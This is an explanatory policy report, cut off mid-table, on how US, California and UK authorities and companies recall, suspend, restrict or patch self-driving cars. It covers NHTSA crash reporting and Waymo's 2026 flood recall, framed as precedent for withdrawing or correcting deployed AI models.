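# Recalls, suspensions and rollbacks of self-driving cars as a precedent for withdrawing or patching AI models

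## Who can take a self-driving car off the road, and on what grounds?

Self-driving cars can do all the driving, at least in some conditions, with no human at the controls. Several companies now carry passengers in them in American cities. When a car injures somebody or breaks traffic law, the company can send it new software, go back to an earlier version or stop the service. A regulator can press for a recall or take away the company's permission to operate its cars. Companies and regulators have used these measures since 2018, leaving one of the few records of how people correct or withdraw an AI system after its release. Governments and developers now face similar decisions about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and can look to the record on cars for precedent.

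The law that applies to a car depends on how much of the driving its system does. The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the human drives, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2, known as driver assistance, it handles both, but a human must supervise at all times. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. From Level 3 upward the system does all the driving. A Level 3 system may prompt a human to take over. A Level 4 system needs no human within its operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and places in which it may drive. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere a person could. Engineers and lawyers call systems at Levels 3 to 5 automated driving systems, or ADS. The robotaxis of Waymo, which Alphabet owns, are at Level 4.

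California's permit rules cover Levels 3 to 5 but not Level 2, under the definitions in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) restates that federal regulators class systems at all of these levels as "motor vehicle equipment". Federal defect law therefore covers both a supervised Tesla running Level 2 software and a driverless Waymo, but California has no self-driving permit to take away from the Tesla because it doesn't need one.

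### The federal route: proving a defect

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles by setting safety standards for new ones and overseeing recalls. The states regulate how vehicles are used by writing traffic law and licensing drivers. They also keep authority over liability and insurance, as Automotive Fleet noted in 2016 when the first federal policy on automated vehicles appeared.

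The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve vehicles before sale. Each maker certifies that its own vehicles meet federal standards. Those standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but not yet how a computer should drive. NHTSA has encouraged developers to submit safety self-assessments for nearly a decade, but it does not approve or comment on them, as the law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said in July 2026 that the agency wanted to define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars, with tests to measure them, before the current presidential term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

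The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), another federal body, investigates selected crashes, determines their probable causes and issues recommendations. It cannot order a recall or take a fleet off the road, and regulators and companies may decline its recommendations.

NHTSA's main power over a self-driving car begins once the car is on the road, and it depends on whether the car has a safety defect, which is possible even if the car meets every federal standard. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act says only that a "defect" includes any defect in performance, construction, a component or material. The more useful test is in its definition of "motor vehicle safety" as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury when an accident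 happens.

The federal appeals court in Washington clarified the test in two decisions against General Motors. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, it held that a significant number of failures in normal use can establish a defect, even if the government has not identified the engineering cause. In a 1977 case about steering parts, it treated the failure of a vital component as an unreasonable risk. The 1975 holding suits software well because engineers often cannot trace a trained system's bad decision to one faulty line of code, and NHTSA does not have to do so if it can show a pattern of failures.

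The maker has the first duty to act. A company that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it bears on safety must notify NHTSA and the owners and fix the defect free of charge. Within five working days of that decision, federal regulations require it to file a recall report, a public document that describes the defect, its chronology and the remedy. This whole legal process is called a recall, though owners need not return anything and a recalled car may keep driving. Under section 30118 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a maker that considers its defect inconsequential can apply for an exemption, which NHTSA may grant only after public notice and a chance for others to comment.

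If the maker does not act, NHTSA can investigate on its own. It draws on owners' complaints, press reports, crash reports that companies must file under a 2021 standing order, and petitions for a defect proceeding, which any interested person may file under the U.S. Code (2009). NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation. Its staff ask the maker for data and try to establish how common and how dangerous the problem is. If they are still concerned, they upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, the most intensive investigation the office conducts. They can close the case at either stage.

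When NHTSA's staff conclude that a defect exists, they can send the maker a recall request letter. The maker may refuse, in which case NHTSA must issue an initial decision, publish it, and hear evidence from the maker and anyone else before it reaches a final decision. If it finally decides that there is a safety defect, it must order the maker to notify owners and provide a remedy. The maker can still contest the order in federal court.

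NHTSA rarely orders a recall. Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* (2026), a law firm's commentary, covers the order of April 29, 2026, on replacement air bag inflators stamped with the name code of a Chinese company, DTN. The case shows how quickly the formal process can move. NHTSA received the first complaint of a fatal rupture in June 2023. It opened an engineering analysis in October 2025, skipping the preliminary evaluation, then published its initial decision on April 2, 2026 and allowed 15 days for comment. By the time of the order, twelve inflators had ruptured, killing ten people and severely injuring two, according to NHTSA's *Final Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators* contain a defect.

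DTN objected that nobody had proved that the inflators caused the deaths, or even that DTN had made them. NHTSA cited autopsy and police reports on the deaths, and replied that who made the inflators did not affect whether they were defective. Few cases would be so one-sided. Lawyers at Sidley suspect that NHTSA moved fast partly because it expected no serious court fight. They contrast another inflator case, in which the agency published a much longer supplemental initial decision in 2024 and had still not finished in 2026. A case against a well-funded developer defending its driving software would probably be more like that one.

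This explains why almost every recall is called "voluntary". Of the 997 recalls of vehicles and equipment that began in the United States in 2025, Sidley counts 88% as "uninfluenced", meaning that the maker acted without NHTSA's involvement. The other 12%, about 120 "influenced" recalls, followed an NHTSA investigation, but the agency did not issue an order in any of them. "Voluntary" here means only that the maker filed the report itself. The maker had a legal duty to file once it recognized the defect, and in the influenced cases NHTSA had also been investigating. The maker does keep a good deal of control over the wording of the defect, the choice of remedy and the timing.

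### Can NHTSA stop the cars at once?

NHTSA cannot order cars already in ordinary use off the road. Under the Safety Act, it must let the maker present its case before making a final decision, and it must make that decision before issuing an order. If the maker then sues, *49 USC 30121* lets NHTSA require a provisional notice to owners, which must state that the government has found a defect and that the maker disputes it. Owners may still drive the car after receiving the notice. Even a final order, like the one on inflators, bans sale and import and requires a remedy but does not forbid owners to drive. NHTSA and makers sometimes urge people to park a recalled car until it is repaired, but an owner who ignores them breaks no federal recall law.

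Federal officials have emergency powers over other kinds of transport. Under the U.S. Code's *Emergency authority* section, the Secretary of Transportation "immediately may order restrictions and prohibitions" when an unsafe condition on the railways creates an emergency. Trucking regulators can act against an "imminent hazard". For hazardous cargo, the Code of Federal Regulations' *386.72 Imminent hazard* defines this as a substantial likelihood of death or serious harm before a formal proceeding could end. A driverless truck in interstate commerce could therefore face a federal stop order that a privately owned car would not.

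The Obama administration twice raised the idea of giving NHTSA a similar power. In 2015 it included an "imminent hazard" power in a $478 billion transport bill, which would have let the agency order carmakers to stop selling dangerous vehicles, according to Gardner Business Media's *White House Proposes Stop-Sale Power for NHTSA*. NHTSA's 2016 policy on automated vehicles, *Accelerating the Next Revolution in Roadway Safety*, listed further powers that Congress might grant, including cease-and-desist orders for serious and immediate risks, some form of approval before sale, and clearer authority over software changes after sale. The White House's *Encouraging Safe and Responsible Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (2016) also described such measures as powers the agency might seek in future. The recall provisions of the Safety Act still give NHTSA no general power to halt cars in use.

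The exception is some unconventional vehicles that run on American roads only because NHTSA has exempted them from a standard or permitted their import for testing. NHTSA can attach conditions to that permission or withdraw it. In February 2020 it halted passenger service on driverless shuttles made by the French company EasyMile after a passenger in Columbus, Ohio, fell from a seat. It did not have to prove a safety defect first, because the shuttles were operating with its permission.

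With ordinary vehicles, the agency has to rely on persuasion while a case is pending. On July 8, 2026, it wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, including cars that drove into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. The letter, as quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), described the problem as a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare edge case. The letter took no cars off the road, but that wording is close to how defects are described, and a developer's lawyers would presumably read it as a warning of possible further action.

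### California's permits

States can move faster because a company needs their permission in the first place. California has the most detailed system. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means operation outside a test program. To deploy, a company must satisfy the DMV that its system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The phrase resembles the federal test, and Covington notes that the rules do not define it. But in California the company has to show that the risk is not unreasonable, whereas under the federal test NHTSA has to show that it is.

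Until April 2026, the California DMV could suspend or revoke a deployment permit but had no formal power to impose a milder restriction. Most grounds, such as a misleading application, required 30 days' written notice. Under the former *Section 228.20* of the California Code of Regulations, the department could suspend a permit immediately on a few others, including misrepresentation of safety information and a finding that the vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation". In August 2023, when the General Motors subsidiary Cruise had a run of disruptive incidents in San Francisco, the DMV wanted a milder measure than suspension and needed the company's agreement to halve its fleet. Cruise lost its driverless permits two months later. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) presents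 the department's new powers as modeled on that earlier agreement.

Rules the DMV adopted on April 28, 2026 let it restrict a company's operations without the company's consent. It can cut the number of cars in an area, narrow the conditions they may drive in, shorten their hours or require a person on board. The department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also lists limits on speed and weather. Because the limits can apply to a type of road, the department could also close freeways to a company's cars. Waymo suspended its own freeway service in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, Claims Journal reported that July.

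How fast the California DMV can act depends on the ground it chooses. Its *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires 30 days' notice if the department relies on an unreasonable risk, a failure to answer its questions, a lapse in insurance or most other breaches. A company that asks for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order gets one before the order takes effect. The department can suspend, revoke or restrict a permit immediately for an imminent hazard, which must involve a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep running until an investigation is complete. The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, and the cars stay off the road in the meantime.

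The imminent hazard standard is more precise than the old standard of "not safe for the public's operation", and arguably harder to meet, because the hazard must be both severe and urgent. The wording of the deployment rules may also cause disputes. The unreasonable-risk ground and the power of immediate restriction both refer to the conduct of "testing", although the companies they cover have moved beyond testing. The separate power to suspend for an imminent hazard correctly refers to deployment.

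The California DMV may immediately suspend vehicles that are under an open federal (NHTSA) recall concerning their automated driving system. The 2018 rules already allowed this. The suspension must be limited to the recalled vehicles. The 2026 rules also require the company to send the department a copy of its recall report on the day it files with NHTSA. A developer that recalls its whole California fleet therefore gives the state a legal basis for stopping that fleet the same day, although the DMV need not use it.

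The DMV lifts a restriction or suspension once the company has satisfactorily explained how it dealt with the deficiencies, but a manufacturer that recalls its software needs no certificate from NHTSA to keep driving. The state's control over software still has a gap. Companies must obtain an amended permit for seven kinds of change, including a new type of road, a new area, and a rise of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed, but not for a new version of the driving software. A company can therefore change how its cars behave within the permitted conditions without asking the state first.

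In California, a robotaxi company needs permission from the DMV to drive and from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The commission regulates passenger carriers, and the 2026 rules do not change its requirements. The two agencies' decisions can conflict. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the commission approved round-the-clock commercial service for Cruise days before the incidents that led the DMV to seek a smaller fleet. If the commission withdraws its permit, the company must stop offering paid rides but may still drive under any DMV permits it holds.

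Local police and other emergency officials have a narrower power. In an emergency, they can mark out an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Other states have simpler arrangements. Texas, for example, can suspend, revoke or cancel a company's authorization if it determines that a vehicle is "not in safe operational condition", under the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Chapter 220*.

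Congress may change who has the power to take self-driving cars off the road. The SELF DRIVE Act would require each developer to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe, and make it available to regulators (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Developers could certify their own safety cases, and the draft would stop states from regulating vehicles that have one on file, with a possible exception for rules on vehicles already in use, Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026. House members advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 that February (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026). If it became law in that form, states could lose much of their control over self-driving cars through permits, and no federal permit would replace it.

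### Approval and supervision in Britain

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts approval and withdrawal in one national system. The Secretary of State for Transport authorizes a vehicle for self-driving only if it passes a test showing that it can drive itself safely and legally. The safety principles behind that test must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a more concrete benchmark than unreasonable risk. A named company is accountable for how each authorized vehicle drives, and a service with no responsible person on board also needs a licensed operator.

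After approval, the government can still demand information from a company, order it to correct a problem, fine it, and change, suspend or withdraw its authorization. Separate inspectors investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. In 2025 ministers set a target of bringing the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so Britain has little experience of using these powers so far.

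### The measures compared

| Measure | Who can use it | Legal test | Speed | Do the cars stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or rollback | The company | None | As fast as the company can act | In a pause, yes; in a rollback, not necessarily |
| Voluntary recall | The maker | Safety defect, by its own decision | Report due within five working days of that decision | Not unless the maker chooses |
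| Ordered recall | NHTSA | Safety defect, after evidence and comment | Six months in the 2026 inflator case; often far longer | No; sales stop |
| Suspension with notice | California DMV | Unreasonable risk or breach of the rules | 30 days; a timely hearing request can delay it | Yes, in California |
| Immediate suspension | California DMV | Imminent hazard, safety misrepresentation, open ADS recall and a few others | At once; hearing within 21 days of a request | Yes, in California |
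| Permit restriction | California DMV | As for suspension, where a full stop is unnecessary | 30 days, or at once for an imminent hazard | Only in the restricted places, hours or conditions |
| Loss of passenger permit | California Public Utilities Commission | Breach of its passenger-service rules | Depends on the commission's procedure | Paid rides stop |
| Emergency avoidance area | California emergency officials | An emergency | Company must direct cars within two minutes | They leave or avoid the area |
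| Safety recommendation | NTSB | None; advice only | Usually after a long investigation | No |
| Suspension or withdrawal of authorization | UK Secretary of State | Vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test, or company breaches its duties | Ordinarily after notice | They may no longer drive themselves |

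## How do regulators learn that a self-driving system has failed?

NHTSA learns of crashes mainly through its Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021, which requires named companies to report crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance. The order does not cover traffic violations that don't lead to a crash, so regulators have to learn of those in other ways, such as from news footage or school-bus cameras.

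Carmakers already sent NHTSA "early warning" reports before 2021, but these were of little use for detecting self-driving failures. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a filing with the White House budget office, explains that carmakers submit them only quarterly, and only after a third party has alleged a defect. The reports also don't identify which cars have automation. The 2021 order relies on a clause of the Safety Act that lets NHTSA require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions".

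### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, in effect since June 16, 2025, binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves. In May 2026 it covered 106 companies, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers of chips and software. The order counts test cars with a safety driver as automated. Private owners don't have to report anything.

The order defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company's car counts as involved if somebody alleges that its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others, even if the car itself touched nothing.

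The company must report a crash only if the system was engaged between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. Failed attempts to switch the system on also count. NHTSA chose 30 seconds to allow for the handover between human and computer, and for drivers who are confused about who is in control. The rule also covers crashes in which the system hands back control just before impact.

The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice". Under the order, notice can come from a signal from the car, a lawsuit, a customer's phone call or a news story, even if the company has not verified it. The table shows what the company must then report. If a crash fits more than one row, the earliest deadline applies.

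| What happened, with the system engaged | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody died or went to hospital for treatment | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other "vulnerable road user" | Within five days | Within five days |
| An air bag deployed | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Within five days | No report |
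| Property damage probably exceeds $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |
| The car broke traffic law but there was no collision | No report | No report |

After filing a five-day report, the company must file an update if it receives materially new information on certain points, such as the severity of an injury or whether the system was engaged. The update is due by the 15th of the month after the company receives the information. It does not have to seek out new information.

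NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, and the written narrative of the crash. A company that files a late, incomplete or untruthful report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise paid penalties over crash reports that did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

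### Two incidents under the rules

Suppose a robotaxi knocks down a pedestrian, who walks home with a bruised arm. The impact counts as a crash because of the bruise, and the company has five days to report it to NHTSA because the car hit a pedestrian, even though nobody went to hospital. If the car alerts the company on a Tuesday, the report is due on Sunday, since NHTSA does not extend this deadline for weekends. The company cannot wait to find out whether the software was at fault. If it learns in July that the pedestrian needed hospital treatment, it must file an update by August 15. The same rules would apply if a safety driver had taken the wheel 20 seconds before the impact.

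Suppose the same robotaxi drives around a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Children are getting off the bus, but the robotaxi doesn't hit anyone. The maneuver is illegal and could easily have killed a child. Because there was no impact, it doesn't count as a crash, so the company doesn't have to file a five-day or monthly report, even if the robotaxi's cameras recorded the whole maneuver. The company would have to file a recall report only if it judged the behavior to be a safety defect.

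On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street in Atlanta, stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it near disembarking students. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation 25 days later. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists "Media Reports" as the prompt and records no crashes or injuries. Partly because Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high". It had to estimate this because it had received no reports of such incidents under its crash-reporting order.

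### How the order has changed

NHTSA's 2021 order required 108 companies to report crashes within 24 hours (Inside Global Tech, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting*, 2021). An amendment that August changed only the reporting website and form. The second amendment, which took effect in May 2023, introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and a new definition of "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023).

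The third amendment, in 2025, cut back the requirements and abolished the one-day deadline, which by then covered deaths, hospital treatment and crashes involving vulnerable road users. NHTSA gave the budget office two main reasons: companies had to keep staff on call every weekend and holiday, though the agency often did not follow up for several days, and most companies contacted NHTSA directly anyway after a particularly notable crash. The second reason is a little uncomfortable because it relies on the goodwill of the companies that the order is meant to monitor.

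Other changes narrowed what companies report. They no longer have to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor. A crash that involves a vulnerable road user no longer goes on the serious track for that reason alone. A vehicle must hit that person, though an injury or air bag deployment can still trigger a report. Makers of Level 2 systems no longer report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing. Companies with nothing to report no longer have to confirm that every month, and usually only one company now reports each crash. NHTSA estimates that the industry now spends 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319.

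The third amendment runs for three years from April 24, 2025. But under the Paperwork Reduction Act, NHTSA also needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect the reports. OMB last approved this on March 6, 2023, for three years. On March 4, 2026, two days before that period ended, NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that it would seek an "extension" of a current approval. By late May, it was requesting the "reinstatement" of a previous approval, in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

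The change in wording suggests that the approval had lapsed, although the agency's supporting statement still called it current. If it had lapsed, a company might have had an argument for not reporting, because the Act excuses people from answering a federal request that lacks a valid approval number. NHTSA's published filings do not show whether OMB has since granted the renewal. Companies did keep reporting, and Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, an independent tracker, lists robotaxi crashes from July 2026.

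NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation. While the second amendment was in force, the agency announced that it would propose the rule that November, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. In May 2026 it was still "planning a rulemaking".

### Should companies report near misses?

The renewal drew fourteen comments. Most supported keeping the order, and many asked for changes. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses or of cases where the automation intervened and prevented a collision. It argued that such reports would add to companies' burden, and that the 2025 amendment had deliberately focused on the kinds of report that had most informed its investigations. It also said that it can learn of problems from complaints and the media, and can ask a company for more data once it investigates.

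The limited past use of near-miss reports in investigations is a weak argument against requiring them, because companies never had to file them. The reporting burden is a more serious objection. A robotaxi brakes or swerves around people all day, and someone would have to decide which of those events were near misses. NHTSA defends its definition of a crash partly because it spares companies "subjective judgment calls" of this kind.

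But a narrower duty would avoid most of that difficulty. NHTSA could list specific violations, such as passing a stopped school bus or driving into an active emergency scene, and require companies to report each one they learn of. The agency would not have to define a near miss. Each report would also cost little. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours of staff time, at a cost of about $253, and that the whole program costs the industry roughly $2.4 million a year. Anyone drafting incident-reporting laws for AI models has to make the same choice between waiting for harm and collecting earlier signs of it.

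The public seems to favor the wider duty. Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, surveyed 2,228 American adults in January 2026, and 89% said companies should have to tell regulators about collisions "or other incidents that jeopardize safety". The question did not mention the cost and combined crashes with other incidents, so the result is only rough evidence of public views on reporting near misses. NHTSA has kept the option of reconsidering the order's scope when it writes the permanent rule.

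### What the crash reports can and cannot show

NHTSA uses the reports to pick out crashes that deserve a closer look. In October 2024, it opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name, after four reports of crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency says Level 2 reports have informed "numerous" investigations but gives no total. In answering the budget office's question about how it has actually used the information it collects, NHTSA describes the purpose of the reports but not how many investigations or recalls they have led to, which makes it hard to judge how well the program works.

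NHTSA expects about 9,574 crash reports a year under the current rules. Of these, 3,704 would be first reports of crashes involving Level 2 systems and 5,425 of crashes involving automated driving systems. The rest would be updates. Platform Aeronaut has matched 2,686 reports to the robotaxi and other driverless fleets it tracks.

These totals are weak evidence of which technology is safer. Level 2 systems are in millions of cars, while Waymo had about 2,000 when NHTSA opened the school-bus case, yet the agency expects more reports about automated driving systems. Companies that operate these systems must report minor crashes, and their cars have many sensors and send back detailed data, so the company nearly always knows when one has hit something. The maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may hear of a crash only if the owner calls.

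NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, explains that comparing companies has the same problem, because they do not have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. If one company has 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 10 in one million, the first reports more crashes but has only two per million miles, compared with ten for the second. Some reports are also duplicates, some companies have confused Level 2 driver assistance with automated driving, and initial reports may rest on unverified allegations.

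In 2026 commenters asked NHTSA to add mileage to its crash-reporting order. NHTSA refused because it regards the order as an early-warning system and does not intend it to produce scorecards. That is a reasonable description of the order's purpose, but the refusal leaves the public without an official crash rate for any robotaxi company. Researchers have to find mileage elsewhere, often from the companies themselves.

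Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that many companies had "drastically underreported crashes" and that the third amendment did not address this. The organization's 2026 comment attributed part of the problem to the definition of notice. The definition is broad, but it applies only once some information reaches the company, and a carmaker can arrange its systems so that little does.

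The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, and found that Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not designed those programs to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports says Ford learned of the first crash, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later, and of the second, in Philadelphia, when NTSB investigators contacted it after a month. Consumer Reports wants companies that are technically able to monitor their cars to be required to find and report crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, replying that notice can come from any source, not just the car. That doesn't really answer the complaint, because Ford had no notice of the San Antonio crash from any source for two weeks. Under this definition, a carmaker that monitors its cars closely will report more crashes than one that doesn't, and may look more dangerous.

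Consumer Reports also objects to the redactions. The narrative is often the only part of a report that explains how a crash happened, and Consumer Reports argues that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to keep the details of a crash on a public road confidential. NHTSA replied that federal law requires it to protect confidential business information, even from state governments. A state agency deciding whether to suspend a permit therefore has to demand the redacted details from the company itself.

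Some commenters wanted an outside party to verify companies' crash reports. NHTSA thought this would delay the reports while the evidence was still fresh. It looks for crashes that companies left out by checking police reports, complaints and the press, which works only for crashes that someone outside the company noticed.

### Other ways of finding out

News video does not depend on the company, which is why it could start the Atlanta case, and it can prompt a regulator to act quickly. But somebody has to be filming at the right moment, and a single clip cannot show how often a failure occurs.

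School-bus cameras can help regulators learn that a self-driving system has failed. Many districts install them to catch drivers who pass a stopped bus, and they record robotaxis in the same way as other cars. The school district in Austin, Texas, used them to document repeated violations by Waymo cars. Because the cameras keep recording after a software fix, they can also show whether it worked. But they detect only one kind of violation, and districts without cameras get no count.

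Police and firefighters see failures at emergency scenes, including those that don't involve a collision. Much of the interference NHTSA complained about in its July 2026 letter to developers falls outside the crash-reporting order. A car that blocks an ambulance without touching it generates no crash report, so federal regulators depend on someone at the scene to tell them.

Owners' complaints are a good way for regulators to learn of failures in Level 2 cars, because the owners sit behind the wheel and notice when the system brakes for no reason. Complaints are less useful for robotaxis, because the company usually owns the car and the passenger may be looking at a phone. Passengers and bystanders can use the agency's hotline, but they may not know it exists, or that what they saw was a software failure.

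The company's own monitoring is by far the most complete source. A robotaxi records its surroundings and its decisions, so engineers can search the whole fleet's data for other cases of a failure once they know what to look for. But the company decides what to search for and, outside the reporting rules, what to disclose. A regulator can demand the data, but it first needs a reason to ask. In the Waymo case, a news report gave NHTSA a reason, and the agency then set out to identify similar incidents that nobody had filmed.

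## How does a recall work when the remedy is software?

A company can usually fix a safety defect in its driving software over the air, without physical work on the car. How well this works depends largely on who owns the cars. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can update every vehicle in a day. Tesla's customers own their cars and have to supervise the system, and some have paid thousands of dollars for the feature that needs changing.

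### Waymo's flooded-road recall

On the night of April 20, 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed but drove in, and the water swept it into a creek. Retrieving it took most of that Friday, according to GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*.

According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle "may slow but not stop" on higher-speed roads when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The problem was therefore in how the software responded to the detected water, not in the sensors. Waymo left the form's cause field blank.

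The same day, Waymo changed its maps and tightened its weather rules to keep the cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. On April 24 its Safety Board, an internal committee, decided to conduct a recall. The recall covered 3,791 cars, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter acknowledging the recall, dates Waymo's report to May 1, the legal deadline. The published version is dated May 6.

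Waymo defined the recalled product as its fifth- and sixth-generation driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". A car with the same driving code but new limits on where it could go therefore no longer counted as the recalled product. This makes some sense, because restricting where a system operates can remove a danger just as rewriting its code can. But the cars were still no better at handling a flooded lane. Waymo called the limits an interim remedy and said it was developing a final one.

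NHTSA accepted the filing but marked it "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report describing the final remedy. Waymo does not appear to have announced a final remedy since. It did file such an amendment for a different recall, over freeway construction zones. That amendment, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes the software changes and gives June 29 as the date by which every driverless car had them.

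The official chronology of the flood recall begins on April 20 and leaves out earlier incidents in which floods caught Waymo's cars. About two weeks before that date, GovTech reported, another of its cars was caught in high water elsewhere in San Antonio. Floods in Phoenix had also trapped cars with passengers inside, including during a storm the previous September. Waymo may have had a good reason to omit these incidents, since the recall concerns only higher-speed roads and the earlier cars may have been on slower ones. Still, someone who read only the recall report would think the problem came to light in a single evening.

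### Did the cars keep getting stuck?

On May 20, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. An empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. A passenger in another car told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church parking lot (AJC, 2026). Waymo said that only one car in the city needed recovery and that the storm "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others, according to the newspaper's report on the return of service (AJC, 2026).

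All these cars already had the interim remedy. Waymo said the storm developed so fast that the streets flooded before the National Weather Service issued an advisory. The company added that weather alerts are only one of the signals it uses, but its explanation points to the weakness of the approach. Limits based on forecasts keep cars away from expected floods, but do much less for a car that meets water nobody predicted. The outcome then depends on the driving software, which Waymo was still working on. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main.

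It isn't certain that the Atlanta car showed the same defect, because public accounts do not establish the road's speed limit or whether the car detected the water first. This uncertainty matters less for judging the remedy than it would in a legal case, since the interim limits were supposed to keep cars out of floods and failed to do so in the first month.

Waymo then halted rides in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston by May 21. San Antonio had been without them since late April. The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* adds Nashville to the list. Bryant Walker Smith, a University of South Carolina law professor who studies automated driving, told TTNews that the pause was right in the short term, but that a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does. He thought Waymo would need more data on floods,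 probably from a lot of driving with humans supervising or at the wheel.

During a storm in San Francisco on November 18, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). One passenger spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times, and could no longer reach customer support. The San Francisco Chronicle, quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), reported that another passenger waited half an hour while three remote specialists tried to move the car. Waymo suspended service for the rest of the day, but its cars were already obstructing the streets.

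A car that stops short of deep water is much safer for the people inside than one that drives in. It may be less safe for others, because some drivers had to steer into deeper water to get around the car that stopped on Oak Street. The San Francisco incidents do not show whether Waymo has fixed the original defect, because they happened on city streets and the recall concerned faster roads, where a car has less time to stop.

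### Earlier robotaxi recalls

Waymo and its competitor Zoox, which Amazon owns, had already recalled their software several times. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts six Waymo recalls up to the construction-zone filing of June 2026. The table covers both companies' 2024 and 2025 recalls, with events and dates from their recall reports and public statements. Some intervals are approximate.

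| Recall | Trigger | Vehicles | Days from event to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2024 | Two cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck | 444 | 9 to the first cars, 32 to all |
| Waymo, June 2024 | A car hit a utility pole in an alley | 672 | About 21 |
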